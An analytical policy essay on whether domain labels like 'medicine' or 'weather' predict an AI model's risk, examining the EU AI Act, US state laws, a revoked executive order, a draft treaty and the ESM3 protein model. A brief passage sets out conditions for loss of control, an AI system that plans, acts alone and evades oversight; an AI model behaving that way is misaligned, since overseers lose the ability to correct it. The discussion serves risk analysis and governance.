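# Does Labelling an AI Model by Its Beneficial Domain Predict Its Risk?

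## What a domain label is, and what it would mean for it to predict risk

A domain label is the field, such as medicine, weather forecasting or chemistry, that a developer or a rule assigns to an AI model. Some laws and proposals use these labels to determine how much scrutiny a model gets. A domain-based exemption removes or reduces a developer's duties because of the model's field or stated purpose, on the assumption that a model built for medicine or climate science is less dangerous than a general-purpose one.

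Suppose one company trains a model to find new medicines and another trains a chatbot. The first company should have to run fewer safety checks only if the word "medicine" carries enough information about danger to justify skipping them. It is easy to show that the word carries some information and mistakenly conclude that it carries enough.

### General-purpose and specialised models

A general-purpose model performs many distinct tasks competently. For example, the model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT can translate a recipe, draft a letter and repair a spreadsheet formula. A specialised scientific model learns mainly from the data of one science. A weather model, for instance, learns from decades of atmospheric records and uses today's conditions to forecast the week's weather, but it cannot draft a letter. A specialised model that learns mainly from biological data, such as protein or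 DNA sequences, is a biological AI model, which many authors call a biological tool or biological design tool.

The line between narrow and general-purpose AI is blurry. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes general-purpose AI from narrow AI, which does one task or a few very similar ones, like playing chess. Yet it classifies AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to many different jobs. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also classified AI as general-purpose if it could perform a wide range of distinct tasks within one domain, such as structural biology. A model with specialised data can therefore still have general uses, and whoever drafts an exemption has to decide whether to classify it by its data or its uses.

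Developers can also influence which label a model gets. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) note in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that definitions of a "biological model" often depend on the share of biological data in the training set, and that this share is easy to manipulate.

### From hazard to risk

Safety engineers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", though everyday speech treats them as the same thing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that an advanced AI system is safe, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces this definition of risk to an international product-safety standard. It also gives a 1981 formula by Kaplan and Garrick, which describes risk in terms of what can happen, how likely it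 is, and what follows if it does.

For an AI model, the hazard is the harm it could contribute to if someone misused it or if it failed. The risk is that harm weighted by its likelihood, given who has access to the model, what safeguards exist and what other barriers remain. Drain cleaner, for example, is a hazard in any house, but the risk is much greater if a toddler can reach it.

Risk depends first on capability, since a model that cannot produce anything dangerous poses no hazard of that kind. Access matters next. A developer may restrict a model to vetted researchers or release it with open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, run it and modify it. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as controlling access, leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or training the model to refuse certain requests. Access also affects safeguards, because users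 can remove many of them from an open-weight model, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

Risk also depends on who uses the model and what they can do in the physical world. Peppin and colleagues describe biological harm as the end of a long chain that runs from malicious intention to design, physical product and release. A model may help with the early steps, but the later ones require laboratories, materials and tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire only by doing the work. The paper cites some estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and materials. It concluded in late 2024 that the models then available posed no immediate biological risk. That conclusion is now dated, but the chain is still the right way to think about the problem. The barriers can also change, because general-purpose AI agents can now operate specialised tools for a user, who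 then needs less skill.

A domain label is relevant mainly to a model's hazard. Two identical drug-discovery models, one available only to vetted users and one free to download, have the same label and the same hazard but quite different risks.

Dual-use knowledge or tools can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Peppin and colleagues quote the World Health Organization's description of dual-use work as "intended for benefit, but might easily be misapplied to do harm". Under this description, a good purpose is part of what makes something dual-use, so a label that gives evidence of a good purpose cannot rule out dual use.

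How much a model adds is a further question, and the term for it is uplift: how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other resources they already have. The comparison is essential. In 2023 Soice and colleagues had small groups of students without scientific training use chatbots to explore planning a biological attack, and concluded that the technology would make dangerous agents widely accessible. But they had no comparison group using the internet alone. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, then assigned 45 participants at random to the internet with or without a chatbot, and the plans made with a chatbot did not score significantly higher. (Both studies used models that are now old. Bengio and colleagues report a later study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks, over and above the internet.)

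Authors use "uplift" in different senses, so readers should also check which one an author means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that RAND applies the word to any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for improvements between versions of a model, a comparison that involves no humans.

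### Three kinds of harm

A label might predict one kind of harm well and another badly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts dangers by who, if anyone, intends them. In misuse the user intends the harm, in a mistake nobody does, and in misalignment the AI system itself acts against its developer's intentions. The label on any one model could hardly predict the paper's fourth category, structural risks, because these arise from the interplay of many people, organisations and systems.

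Deliberate misuse is the hardest risk for a domain label to predict, because the label records the developer's intentions rather than the misuser's. It can predict misuse only indirectly, through what models in a given field are able to do. A weather model would be of little use to a poisoner, but a model that contains detailed information about how molecules act on the body might help one.

For accidents, a beneficial-domain label may even predict higher risk, because errors do damage where people rely on the output, and people rely heavily on medical software. Shah and colleagues think that mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause harm on the scale of humanity, because ordinary testing works well when no adversary is trying to defeat it. Many smaller accidents could still happen, and some accidents in biology are large. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement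 on Biosecurity Risks*, developed with an international forum of experts, names accidental as well as deliberate release of harmful biological agents.

Loss of human control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for it: the system can plan, act on its own and evade oversight; it tends to use those abilities harmfully; and people have deployed it with the access and permissions it needs to do damage. A model that takes in a protein sequence and returns a shape meets no part of the first condition. The label looks most useful in this case, but the model lacks those abilities because it is narrow, not because it is connected with medicine. A "medical" agent that runs on a general-purpose model and controls laboratory equipment has the same label and far more of those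 abilities.

### A two-part test

A label is informative if the rate of hazardous models differs between labels. It justifies an exemption only if few hazardous models are in the exempt group and the harm they could do is small.

A made-up example shows the difference between these two standards. Suppose 10 of 1,000 medical models are hazardous (1%), as are 20 of 1,000 other models (2%). A medical model is then half as likely to be hazardous, which an insurer would find useful to know. But exempting medical models from checks would let through 10 of the 30 hazardous models, a third of the total.

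The size of the exempt group matters as much as its rate of hazardous models. If there were 4,000 medical models at the same 1% rate, the label would be as informative as before, but 40 hazardous models would go unchecked, twice as many as there are in the group that is still checked.

*Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* warns of a similar problem in medicine, where a marker strongly linked to a disease may still be poor at separating the sick from the healthy. The strength of the link is usually measured by the odds ratio, which is the odds of disease among people with the marker divided by the odds among people without it. A yes-or-no marker that catches 80% of cases would also wrongly flag about 73% of healthy people if the odds ratio were 1.5, 29% if it were 10, and 7% if it were 50. In the invented example, "not medical" as a marker for a hazardous model has an odds ratio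 of about 2. It catches 20 of the 30 hazardous models but also flags 980 of the 1,970 harmless ones, or about half.

Checks cost money and delay useful medicines, so doing fewer of them could be worthwhile even if a few hazardous models are missed. Cancer screening involves a similar trade-off. *Polygenic risk scores to stratify cancer screening should predict mortality not incidence* explains that, leaving aside overdiagnosis, screening only a higher-risk group has no value when screening is cheap and harmless, but becomes more attractive as the costs of screening rise and as the marker becomes more accurate.

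The same reasoning applies to models. Let *c* be the cost of checking one model and *L* the average harm prevented when a check catches a hazardous one. Checking a group is worthwhile when its rate of hazardous models times *L* exceeds *c*. For medicine that means 0.01*L* > *c*, and for the other models 0.02*L* > *c*. Because the medicine label only halves the rate, exempting medicine alone makes sense only in the narrow range where *c* is between 1% and 2% of *L*. Developers should check every model if *c* is below that range, and checking isn't worthwhile for either group if *c* is above it.

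All this assumes that a hazardous medical model does no more harm than any other hazardous model. If it does five times as much, the expected harm from an unchecked medical model is 0.05*L*, compared with 0.02*L* for other unchecked models, so medical models most need checking even though a smaller share of them are hazardous.

### Why averages mislead when the worst case is very large

Severity may vary by far more than a factor of five. NTI describes a scenario in which a sophisticated attacker uses biological AI tools to cause an event as damaging as the COVID-19 pandemic, or potentially much worse. Suppose, again with invented figures, that nine of the ten hazardous medical models could each do $1 million of damage and the tenth could do $100 billion. The average across all 1,000 models is about $100 million, though no model's potential damage is close to that. A regulator who examines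 50 models at random has a 95% chance of missing the most dangerous one, and will then probably estimate the average at no more than a few tens of thousands of dollars.

Track records have the same weakness. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), a frequentist, who estimates probabilities from observed frequencies alone, may assign a probability of zero to an event that has never occurred, while a Bayesian starts from a prior estimate and so keeps some probability on it. Even by frequentist methods, a thousand models without a disaster are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. That upper limit would be reassuring if the harm were a spreadsheet error, but it is too high for pandemics. Shah and colleagues conclude that developers cannot wait to observe severe harms before deciding how to prevent them.

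The probability of harm also depends on which event is counted. As *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* points out, a system may be unlikely to cause harm in any one interaction but likely to cause it at least once in a year. If each use carries a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one harm in a million uses a year is about 63%. Two people with the same data on a medical model could therefore call it low-risk per use or high-risk per year.

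### What different kinds of evidence can establish

One case of someone turning a medical model to a harmful purpose shows that medical models can be hazardous, but it doesn't show whether the rate is 1% or 50%.

Rates have to come from surveys, in which researchers collect many models and score each one. The result depends on which models they include and on what the score measures. A model's potential for misuse, for example, is closer to hazard than to risk. The informativeness test compares two rates, and a survey that covers only biological tools supplies just one of them. Such a survey can still help with the second half of the test, because the number of worrying models in a group that might be exempted matters whatever the rate is elsewhere.

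A randomised trial that gives a model to some participants and withholds it from others can show whether the model caused a difference in performance, provided the control group doesn't use one anyway. For weapons-related work, the task is usually a harmless substitute, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, so the real danger has to be inferred from the laboratory result. A small trial can miss a real effect, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating any single study as informative about the model, task and users it tested, not about AI in general. If a trial finds no uplift from one drug-discovery model, that is good evidence about that model with those users, but rather weak evidence about other models labelled "medicine".

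## Where laws and proposals treat a beneficial domain as a sign of low risk

Developers in medicine and climate science get lighter treatment under the AI laws discussed below in two ways, although none of these laws exempts either field by name. Some rules exempt models built for a particular purpose, such as scientific research. Others define the models they regulate by criteria that specialised models rarely meet, usually "generality". Such a definition can work as a domain-based exemption even if it never mentions weather or proteins.

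Two other texts explicitly use a domain label. A draft treaty names medicine as a field that may warrant permission to exceed the treaty's limits. An American executive order, since revoked, singled out biological data for more scrutiny.

### The EU's exemption for research

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

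The word "sole" narrows the exemption considerably. A university group that trains a protein model to answer its own research question is exempt. A company that trains the same model and sells access to drug makers probably isn't, even though its customers are scientists. It's less clear whether the university group stays exempt if it posts its model online for anyone to download. The group's purpose was research, but it no longer controls how people use the model, and the exemption has no explicit rule for that case.

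EU laws open with numbered recitals, in which the drafters give their reasons. According to Recital 25 of the EU AI Act, the law should support innovation, respect freedom of science and avoid undermining research. For the same reasons, the drafters excluded research and testing on any model before it reaches the market. The recital's closing lines keep other AI systems within the Act even when researchers use them, so a chatbot that a chemist consults is still covered.

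The drafters' reasons are about protecting science, not about danger, so someone who thought research models were as hazardous as commercial ones could still support the exemption. That makes the exemption easier to defend in principle, but it leaves open how many exempt models are hazardous and how much harm they could do.

In medicine, the Act can treat the domain as a reason for more scrutiny. It applies its full set of "high-risk" duties directly for a list of products that includes toys, radio equipment and medical devices, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. Those duties, which address the risk of accidents, will apply to AI safety components in such products from August 2028. A model that proposes candidate drugs is not a medical device, so AI products in medicine can carry anything from heavy duties to very few.

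The high-risk rules also depend heavily on how the provider describes its system. A system's "intended purpose" is whatever the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Under draft guidance from May 2026, regulators will treat high-risk uses as intended if the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not rule those uses out, according to Mayer Brown. But a provider who describes a narrow purpose still has considerable influence over which rules apply.

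### How a definition leaves out weather models

The Act's duties for AI models are separate from those for the finished products that contain them, and apply only to general-purpose models. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", competently performs "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of many downstream systems. It excludes models that developers are still using for research or prototyping before a market release.

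The provider of any general-purpose model, meaning the company or body that puts it on the EU market, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must also test the models adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

A model enters the second tier if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold. Both routes are open only to general-purpose models, so the duties that deal with dangerous capabilities do not apply to a specialised model outside that definition, however hazardous it is.

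The Act doesn't define "significant generality", but paragraph 17 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a rough test. A model should count as general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video.

The Commission chose compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission added the language requirement because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thinks no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities (paragraph 19).

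Paragraph 20 allows exceptions in both directions, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the test as "not an absolute rule". Suppose a company uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model that only transcribes speech. The model produces text and was trained with ten times the required compute, but the Commission would not call it general-purpose, because transcription is a narrow task. A model that fails the test can still count as general-purpose if it does a wide range of tasks well.

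The guidelines' examples of out-of-scope models include one built specifically for "modelling weather patterns or physical systems", again with 10^24 FLOP. It is out of scope because it generates neither language nor images from text, and its narrow range of tasks supports the same conclusion. Other examples include models that play chess, sharpen blurry images and produce sound effects. The Commission lists these models because they are narrow and doesn't claim that weather models are safe. Whether their level of risk would justify excluding them is a separate question.

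The European Commission says it wanted conditions that are simple to check because many developers have to work out whether the law applies to them. It concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Concern for research also affected the threshold. The Commission's consultation draft had proposed a different one, based partly on models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. The Commission dropped those examples because academic groups and nonprofits had trained the models purely for research, and it did not consider such models representative of what the Act should cover.

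Proportionality is a good reason to spare small developers, but the drafters also wanted the second tier's numerical thresholds to be "strong predictors" of generality, capabilities and systemic risk (Recital 111). If generality is a poor predictor of biological danger, the two-tier structure has a problem by its own standard.

The test seems unchanged so far. At the end of July 2026, Mayer Brown still gave 10^23 FLOP as the current threshold, and the changes it lists from that month's "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to the Act, don't alter the definition of a general-purpose model. (The firm dates the guidelines to 2026, apparently by mistake, since the European Commission's page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025.) The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret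 the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### "Generality" in American state laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, regulates "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model, under the law, is one that is trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Illinois's SB 315 takes much the same approach, as does New York's RAISE Act after amendments that brought it close to California's law.

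Because California's definition uses the phrase "designed for", it depends partly on what the developer intended, whereas the EU definition depends, at least on paper, on what the model can do. A company could train a very large model on genetic data, point to the model's narrow medical purpose, and argue that it never designed the model for generality. A regulator could reply that the model handles dozens of biological tasks.

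This dispute is mostly hypothetical so far, because training biological models takes far fewer than 10^26 operations, so the compute threshold excludes them whether or not they count as general. The wording would start to matter if specialised models used that much compute.

SB 53 also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold applies proportionality to the company instead of the model. It spares start-ups the cost of compliance, but a small company can still build a hazardous model.

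### An executive order that did the reverse

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the US government how they planned to train their most powerful models, how they protected the models' parameters, and how the models performed in safety tests. Until officials worked out a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For a model trained on "primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

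This rule also uses a domain label, but here the label subjects a model to stricter reporting. The label depended on the training data, not the model's purpose, so a company that trained a large protein model to cure cancer would still have had to report it. A single threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed every biological model of the time, because leading biological models take far less compute to train than leading chatbots.

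The order's approach had the weakness that Peppin and colleagues identify, since a developer could add other data until the training set was no longer "primarily" biological. It also only required companies to report, and did not stop them from releasing anything. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

### A draft treaty with a medical exception

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants governments to stop the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and have inspectors monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The ban's threshold is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

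The draft then lets the treaty's technical body authorise exceptions for narrow purposes, such as medical technology or safety evaluations. Here the beneficial domain does serve as evidence of low risk. MIRI is concerned with loss of human control, and a narrow medical model is unlikely to have the abilities needed to cause that. (The broader "Tool AI" argument, that AI built as an instrument is safer than AI that pursues goals, relies on a similar idea.) The exception makes less sense for deliberate misuse, because people can misuse a model that can't plan or act on its own.

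Developers would also have to apply for the exception in MIRI's draft, and the technical body could examine the particular model and attach conditions. Under the EU guidelines, a weather model is out of scope even if no one at the Commission has examined it. MIRI's draft uses the label to decide who may apply, which is a much safer use of weak evidence, but this approach requires an inspectorate that does not exist.

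### ESM3 under each rule

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the American company EvolutionaryScale. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. ESM3 was trained on protein sequences, structures and functions. A user supplies partial information about a protein, such as part of its sequence or keywords for the desired function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to design proteins for vaccines and treatments, so a developer could fairly label it "medicine" or "biology".

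The ESM3 family comes in three sizes. Anyone can download the smallest, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free for academic research. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the company's online service, which filters requests for safety (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*).

To apply the rules, we need to know how much compute went into each version, and the secondary sources disagree. The developers' 2024 paper gives a figure of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, which Qureshi and colleagues assign to the smallest version. But Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, gives about 10^24 FLOP for the largest.

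A rough calculation supports Hopkins. The European Commission gives a standard approximation for models of this general type:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is training compute, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the small units of data that the model processes in training. ESM3's training set had 771 billion tokens. One pass through it takes about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest version, so the published figure of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP corresponds to between two and three passes, which is ordinary. The smallest version needs only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP per pass and would have needed about 165 passes to reach that figure. The figure is almost certainly for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The smallest version, which is the downloadable one, probably used about a hundredth as much compute.

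The table applies each rule to these two versions, using that estimate.

| Rule | Largest ESM3 (98 billion parameters, online access only) | Smallest ESM3 (1.4 billion parameters, free to download) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: research exemption | Not exempt, because it is a commercial product | Arguable: free for research, but from a company that sells the larger versions |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose duties | Probably not covered: enough compute, but no human language | Probably not covered: too little compute and no human language |
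| EU AI Act: systemic-risk duties | Not covered unless the Commission accepts it as general-purpose and then designates it | Same |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Not covered: about 1% of the compute threshold | Not covered |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Covered: about ten times the biological threshold | Not covered |
| MIRI draft treaty | Banned, unless the technical body authorises it | Allowed, possibly with monitoring |

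Only the revoked order and MIRI's unadopted treaty cover the largest version of ESM3. It exceeds the limit for the treaty's ban by only 7%, while the European Commission accepts errors of up to 30% in its own compute estimates. If the treaty were in force, the company would have a strong incentive to train with slightly less compute or to apply for the medical exception.

The smallest version falls outside nearly all of these rules, even though it is the one with open weights. It is probably less capable than the largest version, so it isn't necessarily the riskier of the two. But compute thresholds, like domain labels, don't reflect who can access a model.

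### Whether the AI Act really leaves biological models out

Both Hopkins, a health-security policy adviser at Johns Hopkins University, and Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act as it stands has a gap that leaves out models like ESM3. They argue that the drafters cannot have wanted this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists biological attacks among the systemic risks that providers must assess. Annex XIII of the Act, which contains the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk, gives biological sequences as an example of a type of input and output. But a model that works only with biological sequences will usually fail the language test, so the Annex XIII criteria will not be applied to it.

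Hopkins sees two ways for the Commission to include such models without changing the law. One is to read "language" broadly. ESM3 processes and generates sequences of amino acids whose order carries meaning, much as word order does in a sentence, and paragraph 17 of the guidelines doesn't specify human language. The guidelines slightly support this reading, since the Commission counts computer code as text, and code isn't a natural language either.

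Qureshi and colleagues think the guidelines give little support to that reading. Paragraph 19 refers to speech and to using language to communicate, which suggests human language. The purpose of the test also counts against Hopkins. The Commission chose language as a sign of broad ability, because someone who can write can write about anything. A model that writes only proteins lacks that breadth, even if we call its output language.

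Hopkins's other argument, which relies on the exception in paragraph 20, is more promising. A model that fails the test is still general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and performs a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 can generate new proteins, predict their structures, work backwards from a structure to a sequence, and suggest what a protein does. If generality within a single science is enough, there is a good case that ESM3 qualifies. Bengio and colleagues used similar reasoning to classify AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose.

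The Act itself gives some support for this. As Qureshi and colleagues point out, Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained at scale on large amounts of data, as having significant generality. All three versions of ESM3 are that large. But Recital 99 gives models that produce text, audio, images or video as its typical example, and the Commission's guidelines allow a weather model's forecasts of rain, wind and temperature to count as one narrow set of tasks. Anyone who wants to include ESM3 therefore has to explain why designing a protein and predicting its shape are more distinct than forecasting wind and forecasting rain. There may well be such an explanation, because people use the protein tasks for very different projects, but the guidelines don't provide it.

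Hopkins goes further and suggests that even narrow biological models should count as general-purpose if their outputs can feed into other models, since the combination may be able to do much more than any one of them. This criterion seems too broad to separate general-purpose models from the rest, because almost any model's output, including a weather model's, can feed into another model. The concern about combinations is reasonable, but it would be better to assess the combined system.

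Qureshi and colleagues offer four remedies, which the EU could combine:

- The Commission could interpret "generality" more broadly, accept ESM3 as a general-purpose model, and then designate it as a systemic risk.
- It could revise the guidelines, either by dropping the language requirement or by adding a test for generality within a specialised field. It can do this on its own, because the guidelines are not binding law.
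- Legislators could amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, for example by adding biological models to its export controls on dual-use goods, which do not currently list them.

They consider designation the easiest short-term remedy and would prefer to combine it with new guidelines. However, they pass over one difficulty rather quickly. To designate a model, the European Commission must find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of "the most advanced models", a standard the Commission expects to rise over time. It is unclear whether a protein model from 2024 should be compared with today's chatbots or only with other protein models. The mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII favours the narrower comparison, but even then ESM3 would have to match newer protein models.

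The compute figure is a bigger problem for Qureshi and colleagues. They focus on the small, downloadable version because a malicious user could copy it most easily, and they believe its compute is ten times the EU's threshold. If the calculation above is right, its compute is well below the threshold. Without the language requirement, the rules would then cover the largest version but not the downloadable one, which worries them most. To cover that version, the Commission would have to use the exception in paragraph 20, or legislators would have to let it designate models directly.

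Such an amendment would also fix the underlying fault. The Act currently requires a model to be general before the Commission can consider its danger, but a narrow model can be dangerous in its own field. With the amendment, the Commission could assess danger directly, without stretching words like "language" to cover proteins. The drawback is that amending an EU law is slow.

The legal gap is well established, but the argument also assumes that ESM3 is dangerous enough to be worth regulating, and the evidence for that is weaker. Qureshi and colleagues divide the path to a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, but they call these judgements subjective and acknowledge that they did not test them empirically. Peppin and colleagues, looking at the biological tools of late 2024, doubted that they added much to real-world risk. The gap would matter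 more for a future model with stronger abilities and the same legal status.

Hopkins anticipates the objection that closing the gap would burden useful research with new duties. She answers that the strictest duties would apply only to the most powerful models and that the research exemption would still protect academic work.

Her answer works better for some developers than for others. A laboratory that keeps its model in-house for research has little to worry about. A university spin-off, or an academic group that releases its model for any use, can't be sure that the exemption applies and might have to pay for legal advice. The first tier of duties would require it to spend some time on documentation and copyright, with hardly any benefit for biosecurity, because only the second tier requires anyone to look for dangerous capabilities.

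For that reason, classifying large numbers of biological models as general-purpose would be a poor choice. It would impose paperwork on many harmless models to make a few hazardous ones eligible for proper checks. Direct designation would limit the paperwork to models the Commission has a specific reason to worry about. Hopkins worries that case-by-case decisions may be uneven and will miss models that nobody brings to the Commission's attention. The Commission could reduce that problem by publishing clear criteria for biological models and requiring developers to notify it of models that meet them, as developers of the largest general-purpose models already must.

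## Arguments for and against expecting the label to work

The European Commission leaves weather models out of its rules because they are narrow, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would consider an exception for a medical model because it is medical. Narrowness and a beneficial domain are separate reasons for leniency, and the case for a domain label is strongest when a model has both, as many scientific models do.

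### The case for the label

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) explains that a model that makes good scientific predictions is not an autonomous scientist, because people choose its problem, the form of its inputs and outputs, its training data and the measure of success. A model that turns today's air pressure into tomorrow's forecast cannot take up a different task, send a message or copy itself to another computer, so it lacks the abilities that loss of control requires.

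Narrow models are also easier to test. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) explains that an evaluator knows what a task-specific model should do, can define the inputs it will receive, and can give a second evaluator the same data to repeat the result. To test a model that reads lung scans, for example, the evaluator runs it on scans with known diagnoses that weren't in the training data and counts the errors. No single test like this would cover a chatbot that people use for both tax advice and writing stories.

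The developer of a task-specific model usually knows how it will be used, often because the developer and customer build it together, so both can foresee most of the possible harms. Wang and colleagues go further and treat catastrophic harm, including bioweapons and loss of control, as a danger of general-purpose AI but not of task-specific AI.

Medical developers also answer to other authorities. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, note that a developer who wants to test an unfinished diagnostic system in a hospital needs the patients' consent and official approval. Under Recital 25 (reproduced in the AI Act Explorer), researchers should also follow recognised ethical and professional standards. These checks are a good argument that the label predicts accident risk, because they protect patients from faulty products, but a weak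 argument that it predicts misuse risk. The developer of a model that proposes candidate drugs may never face an ethics committee, because the model has no patients yet. A committee that did review the model would probably not ask what a stranger could do with a downloaded copy.

The label can be defended as an imperfect proxy. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law routinely uses proxies, and that they should be judged by how good they are. They are writing about the largest AI companies and set narrow systems aside, but their worry that overly broad rules will divert regulators' few technical experts from the most dangerous systems applies here too. Wang and colleagues give climate modelling as an example of benign work that a compute threshold could cover.

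### "Tool AI"

The physicist Anthony Aguirre has developed the argument from narrowness in the most detail. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to prevent the development of AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, and to encourage "Tool AI" instead, meaning AI that extends what people can do and stays under their control. He rates systems on three properties:

- **Autonomy** is the ability to carry out long tasks or complex actions without much human oversight. Financial trading bots have it.
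- **Generality** is a wide scope, including tasks for which nobody specifically trained the system. GPT-4 has it.
- **Intelligence** is expert-level performance at whatever the system does best. AlphaFold has it.

Aguirre thinks AI is most dangerous when it combines intelligence, generality and autonomy. Removing any one of these reduces the danger. A brilliant and versatile system that only answers questions leaves people to decide what to do with the answers. A trading bot acts on its own but can only trade. A system with autonomy and generality but little intelligence would probably fail to stop people from switching it off.

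His proposed rules depend on how many of the properties are strong. If one is strong, the developer could train the system freely but might need a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough, before deploying it. If two are strong, the developer would have to register the system before training and submit it to independent audits before deployment. If all three are strong, the developer would need approval to train the system.

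Aguirre counts AlphaFold as intelligent but not general, which puts it in the first group. Bengio and colleagues classify AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, which would put it in the second. The scheme therefore has much the same problem with borderline cases as the EU's definition, and biological models are among those cases.

Aguirre doesn't think tools are automatically safe. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay Keep the Future Human, he compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. A chainsaw has no plans of its own, but a careless owner can still lose a hand, and a malicious one can attack somebody. He worries that tools could give people with bad intentions the help of experts who would have refused to work for them, and he wants strong restrictions on which powerful systems developers can release publicly. He would also require developers who want lighter legal liability for a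 "narrow" system to have a safety case approved by an agency or accredited auditor, rather than rely on the label.

The Tool AI argument is convincing about loss of control, but it supports leniency for narrow models in any field. A "drug discovery" label would also cover Eve, a robotic system in King's survey that chooses and runs its own experiments.

Wang and colleagues' claim about catastrophic harm has a similar limit. They use "task-specific" to mean models that learn one prediction task, almost always from examples with known answers. ESM3 may not fit that definition, because it can do several different jobs and it learned by filling in hidden parts of proteins, much as language models learn by filling in hidden words.

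### Overlapping knowledge

A model that helps prevent a harm often contains information about how the harm arises, which someone else could use to cause it. Designing a safe medicine, for example, requires knowing something about what poisons people. If this is right, a beneficial purpose doesn't make a model harmless, and a health model may even be more hazardous than one that schedules trains. In the best-known example, a 2022 demonstration, researchers used a drug-discovery model for a harmful purpose.

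*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological AI, attributes both public-health benefits and dual-use dangers to the same kinds of model. According to *BioTIER* (2026), chatbot developers lose useful science if they refuse broad categories of biological questions, but may let dangerous information through if they are more permissive. They wouldn't face this choice if useful and dangerous knowledge were easy to separate.

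This argument is about misuse. A pharmacology textbook also contains knowledge about poisons, so the overlap between beneficial and harmful knowledge doesn't alone show that a given model would help someone cause harm any more than textbooks, search engines and older software would.

The overlap may also be confined to a small part of the field. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends narrow restrictions on the data most prone to misuse and would keep the vast majority of biological data easily accessible. Some developers have tried to leave sensitive data out of training. If a model trained without those data can still do its beneficial job but is much worse at dangerous tasks, the overlap was small. If it is worse at both, the critics are right about that model, though they would still need to show that the full version adds something to what people already have.

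### The developer's purpose

A label records the developer's intentions, not a later user's, so writing "for medical research" on the download page does nothing to prevent misuse.

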